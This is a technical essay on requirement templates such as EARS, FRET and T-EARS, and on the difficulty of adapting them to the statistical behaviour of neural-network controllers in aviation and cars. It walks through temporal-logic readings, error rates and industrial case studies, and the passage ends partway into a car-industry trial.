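# Requirement templates for learned controllers: adapting EARS and FRET to statistical behaviour

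## Requirement templates and learned controllers: the basic ideas

A requirement states what a system must do or must never do. A requirement template is a sentence pattern with slots for the component, the circumstances and the behaviour, which an engineer fills in to write one requirement. EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, is a family of five patterns built on keywords like While and When. FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, accepts a restricted English called FRETish and translates each sentence into a logical formula. Engineers developed both for systems with fixed logic, such as engine controllers and autopilots, which either meet a requirement or break it. Neural networks now do some of the same work in aircraft, cars and robots, but their outputs are right only some of the time.

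### Why engineers trace requirements

Developers who follow DO-178C, the foundational software standard in civil aviation, record links in both directions between requirements, source code and tests. This practice is called traceability. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) states that every line of code must trace to a requirement, and every requirement to code. NASA's software engineering handbook explains that these links reveal missing functions, where a design element has no code, and unspecified behaviour, where code has no parent. For its Class A, B and C software, NASA makes the project manager responsible for links from requirements to hazards, design, code and tests.

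DO-178C adds a check on the tests. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and find which parts of the code never ran. Unexecuted code points to a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function.

All of this depends on the top-level requirement. If the programmer and the tester misread it in the same way, the code and the tests will trace to it perfectly, but the aircraft will still behave incorrectly.

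### From prose to logic

Requirements written in ordinary prose are easy to misread in this way. Mavridou's *Let's speak FRETish* takes its examples from a set of challenge problems by the aircraft maker Lockheed Martin. One requirement has an autopilot change from its TRANSITION state to STANDBY when the pilot is in control. It doesn't specify whether this applies at every moment the pilot is in control or only at the moment the pilot takes over, or whether the change must happen instantly or within some time limit. A companion requirement moves the autopilot from TRANSITION to NOMINAL when the system is supported and the sensor data is good. Both conditions can be true together, and then the autopilot must enter two states at once. The writer probably assumed, without saying so, that the companion requirement applies only when the pilot is not in control.

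Formal logic forces a choice between the readings. It works on traces. A trace is the sequence of states a system passes through in one run, such as these six steps of a simplified autopilot (T for true, F for false):

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot in control | F | F | T | T | T | F |
| Autopilot in standby | F | F | F | T | T | F |

Temporal logic describes traces with a handful of operators. "Always p" holds at a step if p is true at that step and every later one. "Eventually p" holds if p is true at that step or some later one. "Next p" holds if p is true one step later. "p until q" holds if q is true at that step or some later one, and p is true at every step from the current one until then. At step 0, "eventually standby" is true and "always standby" is false. "Not standby until pilot in control" is also true at step 0, because the autopilot stays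 out of standby up to step 2, when the pilot takes over. "Next standby" is false at step 0 and true at step 2.

The autopilot sentence, without its starting state, now splits into at least four requirements:

- Always, if the pilot is in control, then standby. The trace breaks this at step 2, since standby comes one step late.
- Always, if the pilot is in control, then next standby. The trace breaks this at step 4: the pilot still has control, and by step 5 the autopilot has left standby.
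- Always, if the pilot has just taken control, then next standby. The trace satisfies this.
- Always, if the pilot is in control, then eventually standby. The trace satisfies this too, but so would one in which the autopilot took an hour.

Few engineers want to write such formulas by hand, and Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, call it unrealistic and highly error-prone to expect them to. Templates keep requirements readable but restrict their grammar, so the writer must either settle points that ordinary prose leaves open or accept a stated default. A FRETish sentence has fields for scope (the operating mode), condition, component, timing and response. One of Mavridou's examples reads "In cruising mode, the autopilot shall always satisfy if altitude_hold then maintain_altitude", and FRET turns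 it into a formula that constrains every step spent in cruising mode. If a sentence also states a probability, FRET produces a formula in PCTL\*, a temporal logic that can bound the probability of future behaviour (*Plenty to FRET About*, 2026).

### What changes when the controller is learned

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. The usual example is a neural network, which computes outputs from inputs through many simple arithmetic operations. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, mostly determine its behaviour. A learned controller is a learned component that chooses control actions, or a control loop that depends on a learned component. A steering system that gets its lane position from a neural network trained on camera images is therefore a learned controller, even if its steering law is ordinary code.

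Guidance from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, distinguishes several ways to train a network. In supervised learning, the algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs on example data closer to the labels. In reinforcement learning, an agent practises in an environment and receives rewards or penalties for the effects of its actions. Developers can freeze the weights before the system enters service or let them keep changing in use. The aviation guidance so far deals almost entirely with frozen networks.

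Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider it practically impossible to map a network's individual weights to the functions it performs, so a requirement such as "detect the runway edge" cannot be traced to a particular line of code. Checking for idle code also loses its value, because a network's program runs the same arithmetic on every input. They cite a case in which a single randomly picked test input exercised all of the code.

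They get round this by writing the requirements above the network in ordinary text and treating the trained network as the detailed design. That works at Level D, the second-lowest of DO-178C's five criticality levels, where the standard sets no objectives for detailed requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the US Federal Aviation Administration has agreed a means of compliance for one Level D network, a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Broader rules are still in draft. SAE International and EUROCAE are planning a standard for machine learning, and their presentation of it, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limits the first issue to supervised, non-adaptive networks up to Level C. EUROCAE lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. EASA published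 its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and had still not issued its responses to comments in September 2026, as Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In June 2026, EASA also invited comments on a proposed extension of its guidance to reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026).

With conventional software, someone has to write code for each requirement and may notice if it is vague. With a network, the textual requirement is the last thing a person can read before the weights, so a vague one is more likely to go unnoticed. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) argues that the real specification of a learned component is its training examples, which can never cover every possible input.

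A network's error rate also depends on the inputs it receives in use. Training tends to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones, so the overall rate changes when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a lane detector errs on 1% of images taken by day and 10% of those taken at night. The same detector has an error rate of 1.9% on a route where one image in ten is taken at night, and 5.5% on a route where half are. It therefore satisfies the requirement "The detector shall be correct 98% of the time" on the first route but not on the second.

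Engineers deal with part of this through the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions, such as road type and weather, for which they design a system. EASA uses "ODD" only for the learned component and "operational domain" for the system around it; the National Academies do not distinguish the two. An ODD sets limits, but it does not determine an error rate unless it also specifies how often each condition occurs within them. Both of the lane detector's routes, for example, could lie inside the same ODD. A system may also misjudge whether it is inside its ODD. The National Academies describe a driving system for freeways, in daytime and good weather, that would use computer vision to check for fog. If that check relies on a learned component, it will sometimes be wrong, and so will any requirement clause that begins "while in the ODD".

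The autopilot requirement referred to internal states, which a program can read directly. "The detector shall report an obstacle when an obstacle is present" refers to the ground truth, the actual state of the world rather than what a sensor or network reports. In service, the system can observe the world only through its own sensors, so it cannot check whether it meets the requirement. Conventional systems have inaccurate sensors too, but there the engineer can usually give the sensor a tolerance and write the logic in terms of its reading. Nobody has a comparable definition of "there is a car in this image". In testing, human annotators supply the ground truth by drawing boxes and attaching labels, and some of those labels are wrong.

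Finally, errors on successive inputs tend to occur together. A camera network processes perhaps 30 images a second, and a condition that causes an error in one image, such as low sun or a worn lane marking, is usually still present in the next. If a detector missed 1% of images independently, ten misses in a row would have a probability of 10<sup>-20</sup>. If the errors were correlated, the same 1% could be a single 36-second gap in an hour's drive, and only the long gap is likely to cause a crash. This matters for any template with a timing slot, because a limit such as "within 2 seconds" applies to runs of images, and the error rate per image gives little information about runs.

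### Where the probability comes from

Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that the outputs of neural networks reflect statistical patterns in the training data but are "neither random nor unpredictable". They reject the description by EUROCAE's working group on AI, which refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems. They seem to be right about frozen networks. Apart from numerical variation, such a network typically returns the same output every time it receives the same image, so if it misses an obstacle in that image, running it again will not help.

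The randomness here is in which situations arise, so "correct with probability 0.99" means that the network handles 99% of some population of situations correctly. The number has no meaning unless that population is specified. Other cases involve true randomness, such as sensor noise or a controller that chooses its actions at random. The National Academies also distinguish between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data and shrinks as developers collect more. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or from things the sensors do not register, such as an object hidden around a corner from a camera, so more training cannot remove it.

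Confidence is separate from the required success rate. Suppose a requirement says that an aircraft must stay within its limits on at least 99% of taxi runs. Testers who observe 299 independent runs without a failure can claim 95% confidence that the true rate is 99% or better, since an aircraft with a worse rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time (0.99<sup>299</sup> is about 0.0495). The 95% measures the strength of the evidence, so testers can raise it with more failure-free runs without changing the aircraft. For the same confidence in a rate of 99.9%, they would need 2,995 failure-free runs. Consecutive images from one run are correlated, so 299 of them provide much less evidence than 299 independent trials.

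Specialists conflate rates with confidence levels. In *Exploring Requirement Specification for Software that Learns*, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2024) discuss one taxiing requirement that must hold 95% of the time and another that must always hold. They call these a lower and a higher "confidence level", but both are rates. A pattern they collected from NASA projects requires software to estimate a parameter to within a margin "with a Y% confidence", which could mean either a rate or a confidence level. "Confidence" has a third meaning, the score a network attaches to its own output. Such scores are well calibrated if, for example, outputs scored 0.99 match the ground truth 99% of the time.

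"Accuracy" needs the same care. Another sample requirement from that paper is that a "robot shall correctly identify rocks with 80% accuracy". A detector can report something that is not there (a false positive) or fail to report something that is (a false negative). Suppose 100 of 1,000 images contain a rock, and a detector reports a rock in 110 images and is right about 90 of them. It has made 20 false positives and 10 false negatives. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 90 out of 110, or 82%. Its recall, the share of actual rocks that it reports, is 90%. Its accuracy, the share of all images it gets right, is 97%. A detector that never reported a rock would have an accuracy of 90% and pass the requirement.

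Precision depends on how common rocks are. If only 10 images in 1,000 contain a rock, and the detector's error rates on images with and without rocks stay the same, it will find 9 rocks and raise about 22 false alarms. Its precision falls to 29%, while its recall is unchanged. A requirement therefore has to specify which error it limits and over what mix of inputs, and the acceptable figure depends on the consequences of each error for the vehicle.

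The slide deck by SAE International and EUROCAE describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is hard to reconcile with requirements that use "always", like the cruising one. A network that is right on 99.9% of images, at 30 images a second, is wrong nearly twice a minute on average, so it soon violates "always". The requirement also contains a mode, a condition, a named component and a response, which may not all fail along with "always". The question is which parts of a template keep their meaning when compliance is measured as a rate.

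## EARS: five sentence patterns from a jet engine control system

Jet engine controllers provide a baseline for that question because their logic is fixed. In 2009, a typical Rolls-Royce control system for civil aircraft engines had two channels, thousands of components and over 100,000 lines of code, and up to twenty suppliers helped develop it. The people who wrote its top-level requirements often had no training in writing requirements, and they mostly used ordinary prose.

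### Rewriting an airworthiness regulation

That year four Rolls-Royce engineers, Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, named eight defects they wanted to remove from such prose:

- ambiguity: a word or phrase has more than one meaning
- vagueness: the text lacks precision or detail
- complexity: one requirement contains several interrelated statements
- omission: a requirement is missing, especially one for when something goes wrong
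- duplication: two requirements define the same need
- wordiness
- inappropriate implementation: the text prescribes how to build the system instead of what it should do
- untestability: nobody can show whether the finished system complies

They did not try to fix conflicts between requirements, such as the one between the two autopilot requirements in the Lockheed Martin example. They also decided against formal and graphical notations, because translating prose into these can introduce new errors and because both authors and readers need training to use them.

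The source text was CS-E 50, the control systems section of EASA's certification specification for engines. Years of amendments had turned the specification into long paragraphs that mixed requirements with design advice and verification instructions. A group that included the company's expert on the specification split each clause into its parts, decided which parts were requirements, and rewrote those in a consistent form. The group began with a few rules of thumb, such as using "when" for events and "while" for states, and revised them as it went.

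### The patterns

Every EARS sentence has the same order: optional preconditions, an optional trigger, the name of the system, "shall", and the response. The trigger counts only if the preconditions already hold. Some of the examples below are shortened or reworded. The one about icing comes from a later summary of the notation, the IEEE International Requirements Engineering Conference's *EARS* (2018), and the rest come from Mavin and colleagues.

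| Pattern | Form | Engine example |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquitous | The *system* shall *response* | The control system shall prevent engine overspeed. |
| State-driven | While *state*, the *system* shall *response* | While the engine is in icing conditions, the control system shall activate the anti-icing. |
| Event-driven | When *trigger*, the *system* shall *response* | When the aircraft commands continuous ignition, the control system shall switch it on. |
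| Optional feature | Where *feature is included*, the *system* shall *response* | Where the control system includes overspeed protection, the control system shall test that protection before dispatch. |
| Unwanted behaviour | If *trigger*, then the *system* shall *response* | If the airspeed fault flag is set, then the control system shall use modelled airspeed. |
| Complex | A combination of the keywords | While the aircraft is on the ground, when reverse thrust is commanded, the control system shall enable the thrust reverser. |

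A ubiquitous requirement applies at all times. "Where" requirements depend on the product the customer has bought, which is known before the engine runs, whereas "While" and "When" requirements depend on what happens in operation.

If/Then has the same structure as the event-driven pattern. Mavin and colleagues gave it separate keywords because, in their experience, early requirements often left out unwanted behaviour, which led to costly rework. For example, a reverse thrust command is normal on the ground, so the requirement uses "when". In flight the command could be catastrophic, so the matching requirement uses "if" and "then", and the response is to inhibit the reverser. They concede that whether behaviour is unwanted depends on viewpoint, since an engine with redundant parts that keeps running after one fails is, in a sense, behaving normally.

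### What the 2009 study supports

The rewriting turned 36 requirements into 47 and cut their average length from 36.9 words to 25.6. The total length therefore fell by only about 9%, from roughly 1,330 words to 1,200. Most of the change came from splitting compound requirements. Mavin and colleagues counted instances of the eight defects before and after the rewriting. They found none left in five categories (complexity, omission, duplication, inappropriate implementation and untestability) and large reductions in the other three.

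They warned that they had no evidence that the rewriting had caught every missing requirement, that the sample was small and included only high-level safety requirements, and that judging vagueness is partly subjective.

All the requirements eventually fitted the templates, but when one did not fit at first, the team either reworked it or changed the rules. The complete fit is therefore weak evidence of how well the templates would work on a new document. The study also had no comparison group. A certification expert and several safety specialists would probably have improved CS-E 50 too if they had spent the same time rewriting it without templates.

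The defect counts also do not measure whether a rewritten requirement still means the same thing. One original clause covers changes of control mode that result from a fault or failure. The rewritten version begins "When the Engine Control System changes operational mode" and so applies to every mode change, which may be sensible but is broader than the original. Another rewrite reads "The Engine Control System shall not cause unacceptable thrust or power oscillations." It is much shorter than the original and separates the behaviour from the instructions for proving it, but "unacceptable" is as vague as before.

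The study therefore shows that a small set of patterns can express one regulation's requirements in shorter sentences. It is weak evidence that EARS itself caused the improvement, and it did not test whether engineers who used the sentences built better controllers.

### Experience since then

EARS spread beyond Rolls-Royce. By 2012 an Intel engineer was teaching it to software developers at a conference (Terzakis, *EARS*, 2012). In *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification*, Darif, El Boussaidi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 133 studies of restricted languages for requirements and singled out EARS as widely adopted in industry. Only 21 of those studies reported any industrial adoption. The evidence behind EARS grew more slowly than its use. The reviewers class the 2009 paper and its 2010 sequel as validated only by examples, though they count a 2016 paper on lessons from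 applying EARS as an industrial case study.

The creators of EARS had hesitated to publish the method because it seemed almost too obvious. *Ten Years of EARS* (2019) calls this simplicity perhaps its greatest strength. In *Knowledge-Assisted Reasoning of Model-Augmented System Requirements with Event Calculus* (2021), the developers of CLEAR, a stricter notation based on EARS, found that the power of EARS lay more in "mindset" than in syntax. Choosing a keyword made engineers discuss what a requirement was for, and the developers particularly valued having to decide between "While" and "When". If they are right, much of the benefit comes from the conversation, and a team that converts finished prose to the templates will benefit less.

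EARS is simple, but it restricts only the frame of the sentence and leaves the slots free. Tommila and Pakonen noted this in *Controlled natural language requirements in the design and analysis of safety*, when they looked for templates for nuclear plant control systems. Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser (2026) make the same point about templates in general in *HM-Req*, and warn that unrestricted vocabulary can reintroduce ambiguity. In the icing example, the state is a fact about the weather, and the pattern doesn't require the writer to say which sensor reading counts as icing.

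### One sentence with two readings

Even with every word in the slots defined, an EARS sentence can have more than one meaning. Mavin and colleagues say that their paper is mainly about syntax and that it does not describe the steps they took to improve semantics. Take the requirement to use modelled airspeed, an estimate that replaces the measured value, if the fault flag is set. Here is a possible run of the controller:

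| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault flag set | F | T | T | T | F | F |
| Modelled airspeed in use | F | T | F | T | T | F |

- Always, if the flag has just become set, then modelled airspeed is in use. The run satisfies this, because the controller responds at step 1.
- Always, if the flag is set, then modelled airspeed is in use. The run breaks this at step 2, when the controller goes back to the measured value although the flag is still set.

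The same choice arises with "When", and the 2009 paper supports both readings. It describes a trigger as an event that initiates the requirement, which suggests a single moment. It also requires the response "if and only if" the preconditions and trigger are true, which suggests a condition that lasts. If the trigger is a lasting condition, "only if" makes step 4 a violation as well, since the controller is still using modelled airspeed after the flag has cleared. If the trigger is a single moment, "only if" would forbid modelled airspeed at step 3, in the middle of the fault, which no one would want. Yet the single-moment reading suits the ignition example, where the response is a single action, switching something on.

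A writer who wants the second reading can use "While the fault flag is set", but the sentence then lacks the keywords that mark unwanted behaviour. Mavin and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggested that unwanted states might need their own template.

Timing is open too. A writer may put "within 0.5 seconds" in the response slot, but no pattern asks for it.

Practitioners read such sentences differently. In *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (2021), Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues asked 104 people who work with requirements to interpret twelve conditional sentences. For two of the three sentences with "while", 84 and 73 participants said the response happens at the same time as the condition. They agreed less about "when". For one "when" sentence, 34 chose "simultaneously", 43 "immediately after" and 19 "at some indefinite point after".

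They also disagreed about "only if". In 51% of all answers, respondents read the sentence as leaving open what happens when the condition is absent; in 47%, they read it as saying that the response must then not occur. Fischbach and colleagues conclude that we cannot assume the equivalence in the EARS paper matches what readers understand. Nearly all the respondents worked in Germany and were not native English speakers, and the survey did not include teams that had already agreed on the EARS conventions. Such teams might do better on "only if", but they would still have to invent a rule for "when". FRETish supplies such a rule by translating each combination of fields into a fixed formula, as *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes.

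### T-EARS: checking the patterns against recorded signals

Researchers at Mälardalen University in Sweden turned the patterns into test programs. Their language, T-EARS (Timed EARS), is for passive testing, in which a test observes the system without sending it inputs. Many such tests can run on the same log of recorded signals. Each test has a guard, which determines when the requirement applies, and an assertion, which must then be true.

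Flemström, Afzal and Enoiu, in *Specification of Passive Test Cases using an Improved T-EARS Language*, define a state as a series of time intervals and an event as a series of instants. The grammar accepts only a state after "while" and only an event after "when", so the writer has to choose between the two readings of the airspeed requirement:

- `while fault_flag == true shall modelled_airspeed == true within 0.5s`
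- `when risingEdge(fault_flag == true) shall modelled_airspeed == true within 0.5s`

If the steps in the run above are one second apart, the "while" test reports a failure at step 2 and the "when" test reports a pass. In the "while" test, "within" means that failures do not count during a grace period at the start of each interval. Neither test checks step 4, because T-EARS ignores the assertion whenever the guard does not apply. This in effect drops the "only if" from the 2009 rule.

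Engineers can also specify how long a response must last, and the order of the timing words matters. Suppose a horn starts one second after the driver presses the button and sounds for one second. It fails "for 1s within 1.5s", which requires the full second of sound to be over by the deadline, but passes "within 1.5s for 1s", which only requires the sound to start by then. Earlier versions let engineers attach such limits to any part of an expression, and testers often got unexpected results.

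Flemström and colleagues also removed parts of EARS. They left out "if" and "then" because these words might cause confusion between states and events, and they dropped the system's name because the signal names imply it. Nesting "while" and "when" is no longer allowed, since the combinations were hard to understand, so an engineer now writes a single guard, such as "when honk button is pressed and engine is running". They also added the keyword `allow`, which makes a test ignore failures shorter than a set length, typically ones caused by how the signals were sampled. The testers therefore needed some tolerance even with fixed logic, but `allow` doesn't limit how often violations may occur.

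*Industrial Scale Passive Testing with T-EARS*, by Flemström, Jonsson and colleagues, reports the main trial, which took place at the train manufacturer Alstom. T-EARS was applicable to 64% (about 74) of 116 safety-related requirements from a project then under way. An Alstom expert then ran two test sessions. In the first, some requirements could not be evaluated because the logs lacked the necessary signals. In the second, the expert planted faults known to be hard to find by conventional testing, and the T-EARS tests detected all of them. This is encouraging, but it rests on one expert at a company whose requirements had helped to shape the language. A later industrial study, *Passive Testing of Vehicular Embedded Systems* (Nicaj, Flemström and colleagues, 2025), found that most functional requirements could be written as guarded assertions and checked on logs. The checks uncovered specific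 issues, and the main difficulties were inconsistent signals in the logs and awkward tools.

T-EARS has no translation into temporal logic, and it can find violations only in logs of recorded journeys. It cannot prove that a controller will never violate a requirement, or detect contradictions between requirements before anything is built.

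## FRET: structured English with exact meaning, tried on an engine controller

FRET fills both gaps. It translates each sentence into temporal logic, which other programs can check against a model of the controller, and it can search a set of requirements for conflicts before anyone writes code. Its designers at NASA's Ames Research Center took some of the sentence structure from EARS, as Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues acknowledge in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*.

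### The fields of a sentence

A FRETish sentence has up to six parts in a fixed order: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. Conrad, Titolo and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements*, illustrate them with an alert that warns of another aircraft nearby (distances in feet):

| Field | Example | If the writer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
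| Scope | In flight mode | The requirement covers the whole run |
| Condition | when horizontal_distance ≤ 250 & vertical_distance ≤ 50 | The requirement takes effect at the start of the scope |
| Component | the aircraft | Not allowed |
| Timing | within 3 seconds | "Eventually" |
| Response | satisfy warning_alert | Not allowed |

FRETish has eight options for scope: no scope, "in", "not in", "before" or "after" a mode, and "only in", "only before" or "only after" a mode. The "only" scopes forbid the behaviour outside the stated period. Readers of EARS disagreed about whether a requirement implied such a ban, but in FRETish the writer has to state it.

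A condition is either present or absent, and there are ten timings: immediately, at the next step, eventually, always, never, within a time, for a time, after a time, until an event and before an event. With the eight scopes, that makes 8 × 2 × 10 = 160 combinations, called template keys. Each key has one fixed meaning, which FRET stores as a formula and fills in with the writer's variables. The component's name doesn't affect the formula. In 2025, Mavridou and colleagues added a probability field and another kind of condition.

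The default timing, "eventually", is weak because it only requires the response to happen at least once between the trigger and the end of the scope, even if hours later. Deadlines also depend on the scope. If flight mode ends two seconds after the other aircraft comes too close, the example requirement holds without any alert because the three-second deadline had not passed.

### From a sentence to a formula

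The EARS requirement to use modelled airspeed when the fault flag is set had two readings. One way to write it in FRETish is `when fault_flag the controller shall immediately satisfy modelled_airspeed`. The translation takes four steps:

1. The sentence has no scope, a condition and the timing "immediately". Its template key is [null, regular, immediately], where "null" marks an omitted field and "regular" an ordinary condition.
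2. A condition fires when it changes from false to true, or at the first step of the scope if it is already true there. The trigger is therefore "the flag is set, and either this is the first step or the flag was not set one step earlier".
3. "Immediately" puts the response at the same step as the trigger: "if the trigger occurs, then modelled airspeed is in use".
4. With no scope, this must be true throughout the run, so the formula begins with "always".

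In symbols, the result is H((f ∧ (FTP ∨ Y¬f)) ⇒ m). Here f is the fault flag, m is modelled airspeed, H means "at this step and every earlier one", Y means "one step earlier", and FTP is true only at the first step. FRET also produces an equivalent future-time formula.

Here is the run from the EARS example again, with a row for the trigger:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
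| Fault flag set | F | T | T | T | F | F |
| Condition fires | F | T | F | F | F | F |
| Modelled airspeed in use | F | T | F | T | T | F |

The run satisfies the requirement because the condition fires only at step 1. The return to the measured value at step 2 makes no difference.

A writer who wants modelled airspeed throughout the fault can move the condition into the response by writing `the controller shall always satisfy fault_flag => modelled_airspeed`. The run violates this only at step 2. Just changing "immediately" to "always" would be too strict. After a condition has fired, "always" lasts until the end of the scope, so step 5 would also be a violation, although the fault has cleared.

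These differences are easy to miss, so FRET shows each requirement as an English explanation and a diagram, and lets the writer try out runs in a simulator. Conrad and colleagues also used a theorem prover to show that a run satisfies the formula exactly when it satisfies the sentence, as the language defines it. A mistake is therefore much more likely to come from the choice of sentence than from its translation.

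### Requirements that no program could meet

A set of requirements is realisable if some implementation could satisfy all of them whatever its environment does, as Mavridou, Katis and colleagues (2021) explain in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*. The two Lockheed Martin autopilot requirements fail this test because they call for both STANDBY and NOMINAL if their conditions hold at the same time.

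A run can satisfy both requirements only if their conditions never occur together. The autopilot does not control its inputs, so no program can guarantee this. Adding "and the pilot is not in control" to the NOMINAL requirement removes the conflict. Engineers could instead assume that the conditions never occur together, but they would then have to show that this is true of the aircraft.

### The ten Lockheed Martin problems

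The autopilot pair comes from a set of ten problems with 74 requirements in plain English. Each problem has a model in Simulink, a graphical tool for designing control systems. In *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues wrote 69 of the 74 in FRETish. Two of the other five were too unclear to interpret, even with a control engineer on the team. Another had a condition that must persist for ten seconds, which FRETish could not express.

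The hardest part was often working out what a requirement meant. One requirement covered roll hold, a mode in which the autopilot keeps the aircraft banked at a reference angle. If the aircraft is banked at more than 30 degrees when the mode engages, the reference must be 30 degrees in the same direction. The team first wrote this with a condition, but saw in the simulator that the response was required only when the condition first became true, which they had not intended. Their second version used "always", and their third began `when in roll_hold mode` and used "immediately", so it applied once each time the mode engaged.

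The team then ran Kind2, a model checker that searches a model's possible behaviours for a violation, and found one. When roll hold engaged at a bank of −90 degrees, the reference was 0 instead of −30, because the model had stored the angle from the previous step. The team rewrote the requirement to use the previous angle, and Kind2 proved that the model met it. The proof confirms what the model does, but the rewritten requirement no longer contains the 30-degree limit. The team thought the model was incomplete or wrong.

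Kind2 analysed 64 requirements. It proved 23, found violations of 23 and could not decide 18 within two hours. A violation may mean a faulty requirement or a faulty model, so the 23 violations are not a count of bugs in the controllers.

FRETish had 112 template keys at the time, and the team needed only seven. Three quarters of the requirements used the simplest one, [null, null, always].

One of the ten problems was a small neural network with two inputs and one output. A typical requirement was that its output stay within 0.01 of a reference value for every pair of inputs in a table. The team easily wrote the network's four requirements in FRETish, but neither Kind2 nor a commercial checker returned an answer on any of them. Even a proof of the typical requirement would not have covered inputs between the table's entries.

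### The engine controller

FRET's developers carried out the Lockheed Martin study themselves, so it gives little idea of how the tool works for anyone else. In *FRETting about Requirements*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2021) report what they believe is the first industrial case by a team that had no part in developing FRET. They worked at Maynooth University in Ireland with United Technologies Research Center, which supplied a Simulink model of a civil turbofan engine controller, 14 requirements in English and 20 abstract test cases (descriptions of tests without actual values). The two groups met for about an hour a month over ten months.

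Twelve of the 14 requirements come from combining three kinds of trouble (sensor faults, mechanical fatigue and unlikely hazards such as a sudden change in outside air pressure) with two situations (the controller is following a new command from the pilot or holding steady) and two goals (meeting the control objectives or staying within operating limits). The other two cover switching in and out of a mode that prevents surge and stall, which are dangerous disturbances of the airflow through the engine.

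In their first pass, Farrell and colleagues simply turned each phrase into a true-or-false variable. The first requirement became `if sensorfaults & trackingPilotCommands Controller shall satisfy controlObjectives`. This has no timing, so FRET reads it as "eventually", and a controller that met its objectives once, an hour after the fault, would comply. But the translation did isolate the phrases that needed definitions. The team found these in the test cases and in discussions with the partner:

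| English requirement | What it turned out to mean |
|---|---|
| "Sensor faults" | A reading too far from its nominal value, or no reading at all |
| "Tracking pilot commands" | The pilot has asked for thrust V2 while the engine is still at V1, and the engine then moves to V2 |
| "Control objectives", with three examples | Only those three: how long the thrust takes to settle, how far it overshoots and how far from the target it ends up |
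| Not mentioned | The requirement applies once the gap between the reference and measured values exceeds one limit, and until it falls below another |

The team wrote these details into 28 more requirements, each linked as a "child" to one of the original 14. The first requirement has three children, one for each control objective. All 28 use the timing "until". Farrell and colleagues say they had misunderstood some of the original text, and that much of the detail came from the discussions and was not in any document. Much of the benefit of EARS also seemed to come from the conversation. The partner found the FRETish versions "much more clear" and said the tool "forces you to think about the actual meaning".

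The partner also checked the child requirements for errors and omissions, yet at least two oddities remain. In one test case for the first requirement, a sensor reading deviates by at most R% from its nominal value, but the FRETish condition applies only if the deviation is greater than R. If R means the same in both, that test will never trigger its requirement. The second oddity is that the condition includes an observed thrust of V1 and the response an observed thrust of V2. With "until", the response must be true from the moment the condition is met, so the thrust would need both values at once. Farrell and colleagues noticed that the variable appears in both places. They expected the response to update it, and warned that this could affect translation into other tools.

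They also complained that FRETish has no way to write "for every sensor", and that definitions recur in so many requirements that changing one means many edits. Another complaint was that the link between a parent requirement and its children has no logical force, so FRET does not check that the children together satisfy the parent. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes the link in the same way.

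*A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) describes two planned routes to verifying the controller. In the first, FRET turns the requirements into contracts, which state what a component must guarantee and what it may assume, and Kind2 checks the Simulink model against them. In the second, engineers translate the requirements by hand for different proof tools. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* reports that the contracts were difficult to produce and attach, apparently because of the industrial model's size. Sheridan, Monahan and Luckcuck (2022) pursued formal modelling of the controller in *A Requirements-Driven Methodology*. The 2025 review gives no proof that the controller meets its 42 requirements. The case is good evidence that FRET helps people find out what requirements mean, but much weaker evidence that it helps them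 verify an industrial controller.

### Which constructs engineers used

The same review counts the FRETish constructs in this case and three others: a hospital ventilator, a rover that inspects hot spots on a map, and a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages in orbit. The "eventually" count includes sentences with no stated timing.

| Case | Requirements | With a scope | With a condition | Timings |
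|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine controller | 42 | 4 | 42 | until 28, eventually 14 |
| Ventilator | 121 | 72 | 70 | next step 50, always 34, eventually 22, until 6, after 5, for 4 |
| Inspection rover | 28 | 0 | 1 | always 13, eventually 13, after 1, immediately 1 |
| Grasping arm | 20 | 0 | 0 | eventually 17, always 3 |

The ventilator's requirements need scopes because most of its behaviour consists of moving between modes. But FRETish has no built-in variable for the current mode, so a writer has to invent one to require a change of mode. The two robots' requirements use almost none of the grammar for circumstances, although five of the arm's requirements have an if-then-else inside the response.

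Nearly a third of the 211 requirements (66) use "eventually". That suits a task the arm must complete once, such as grasping a rocket stage, but it sets no time limit. None of the requirements uses "within". According to the review, the teams used different releases of FRET, and some timings may not have been available to them. Marie Farrell was an author on all four case studies, and the engine and ventilator teams were largely the same, so the counts may partly reflect a few people's habits.

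### A trial in the car industry

In a master's thesis from Porto, *An approach towards rigorous specification and verification of requirements*, Carvalho (2025) compared plain prose, EARS and FRETish on the same material, taken from a project to update car software over the air. A gateway in the car receives the update and passes it to an older control unit that cannot receive updates itself. Carvalho split nine prose statements into 20 requirements, wrote each in EARS and then translated it into FRETish.

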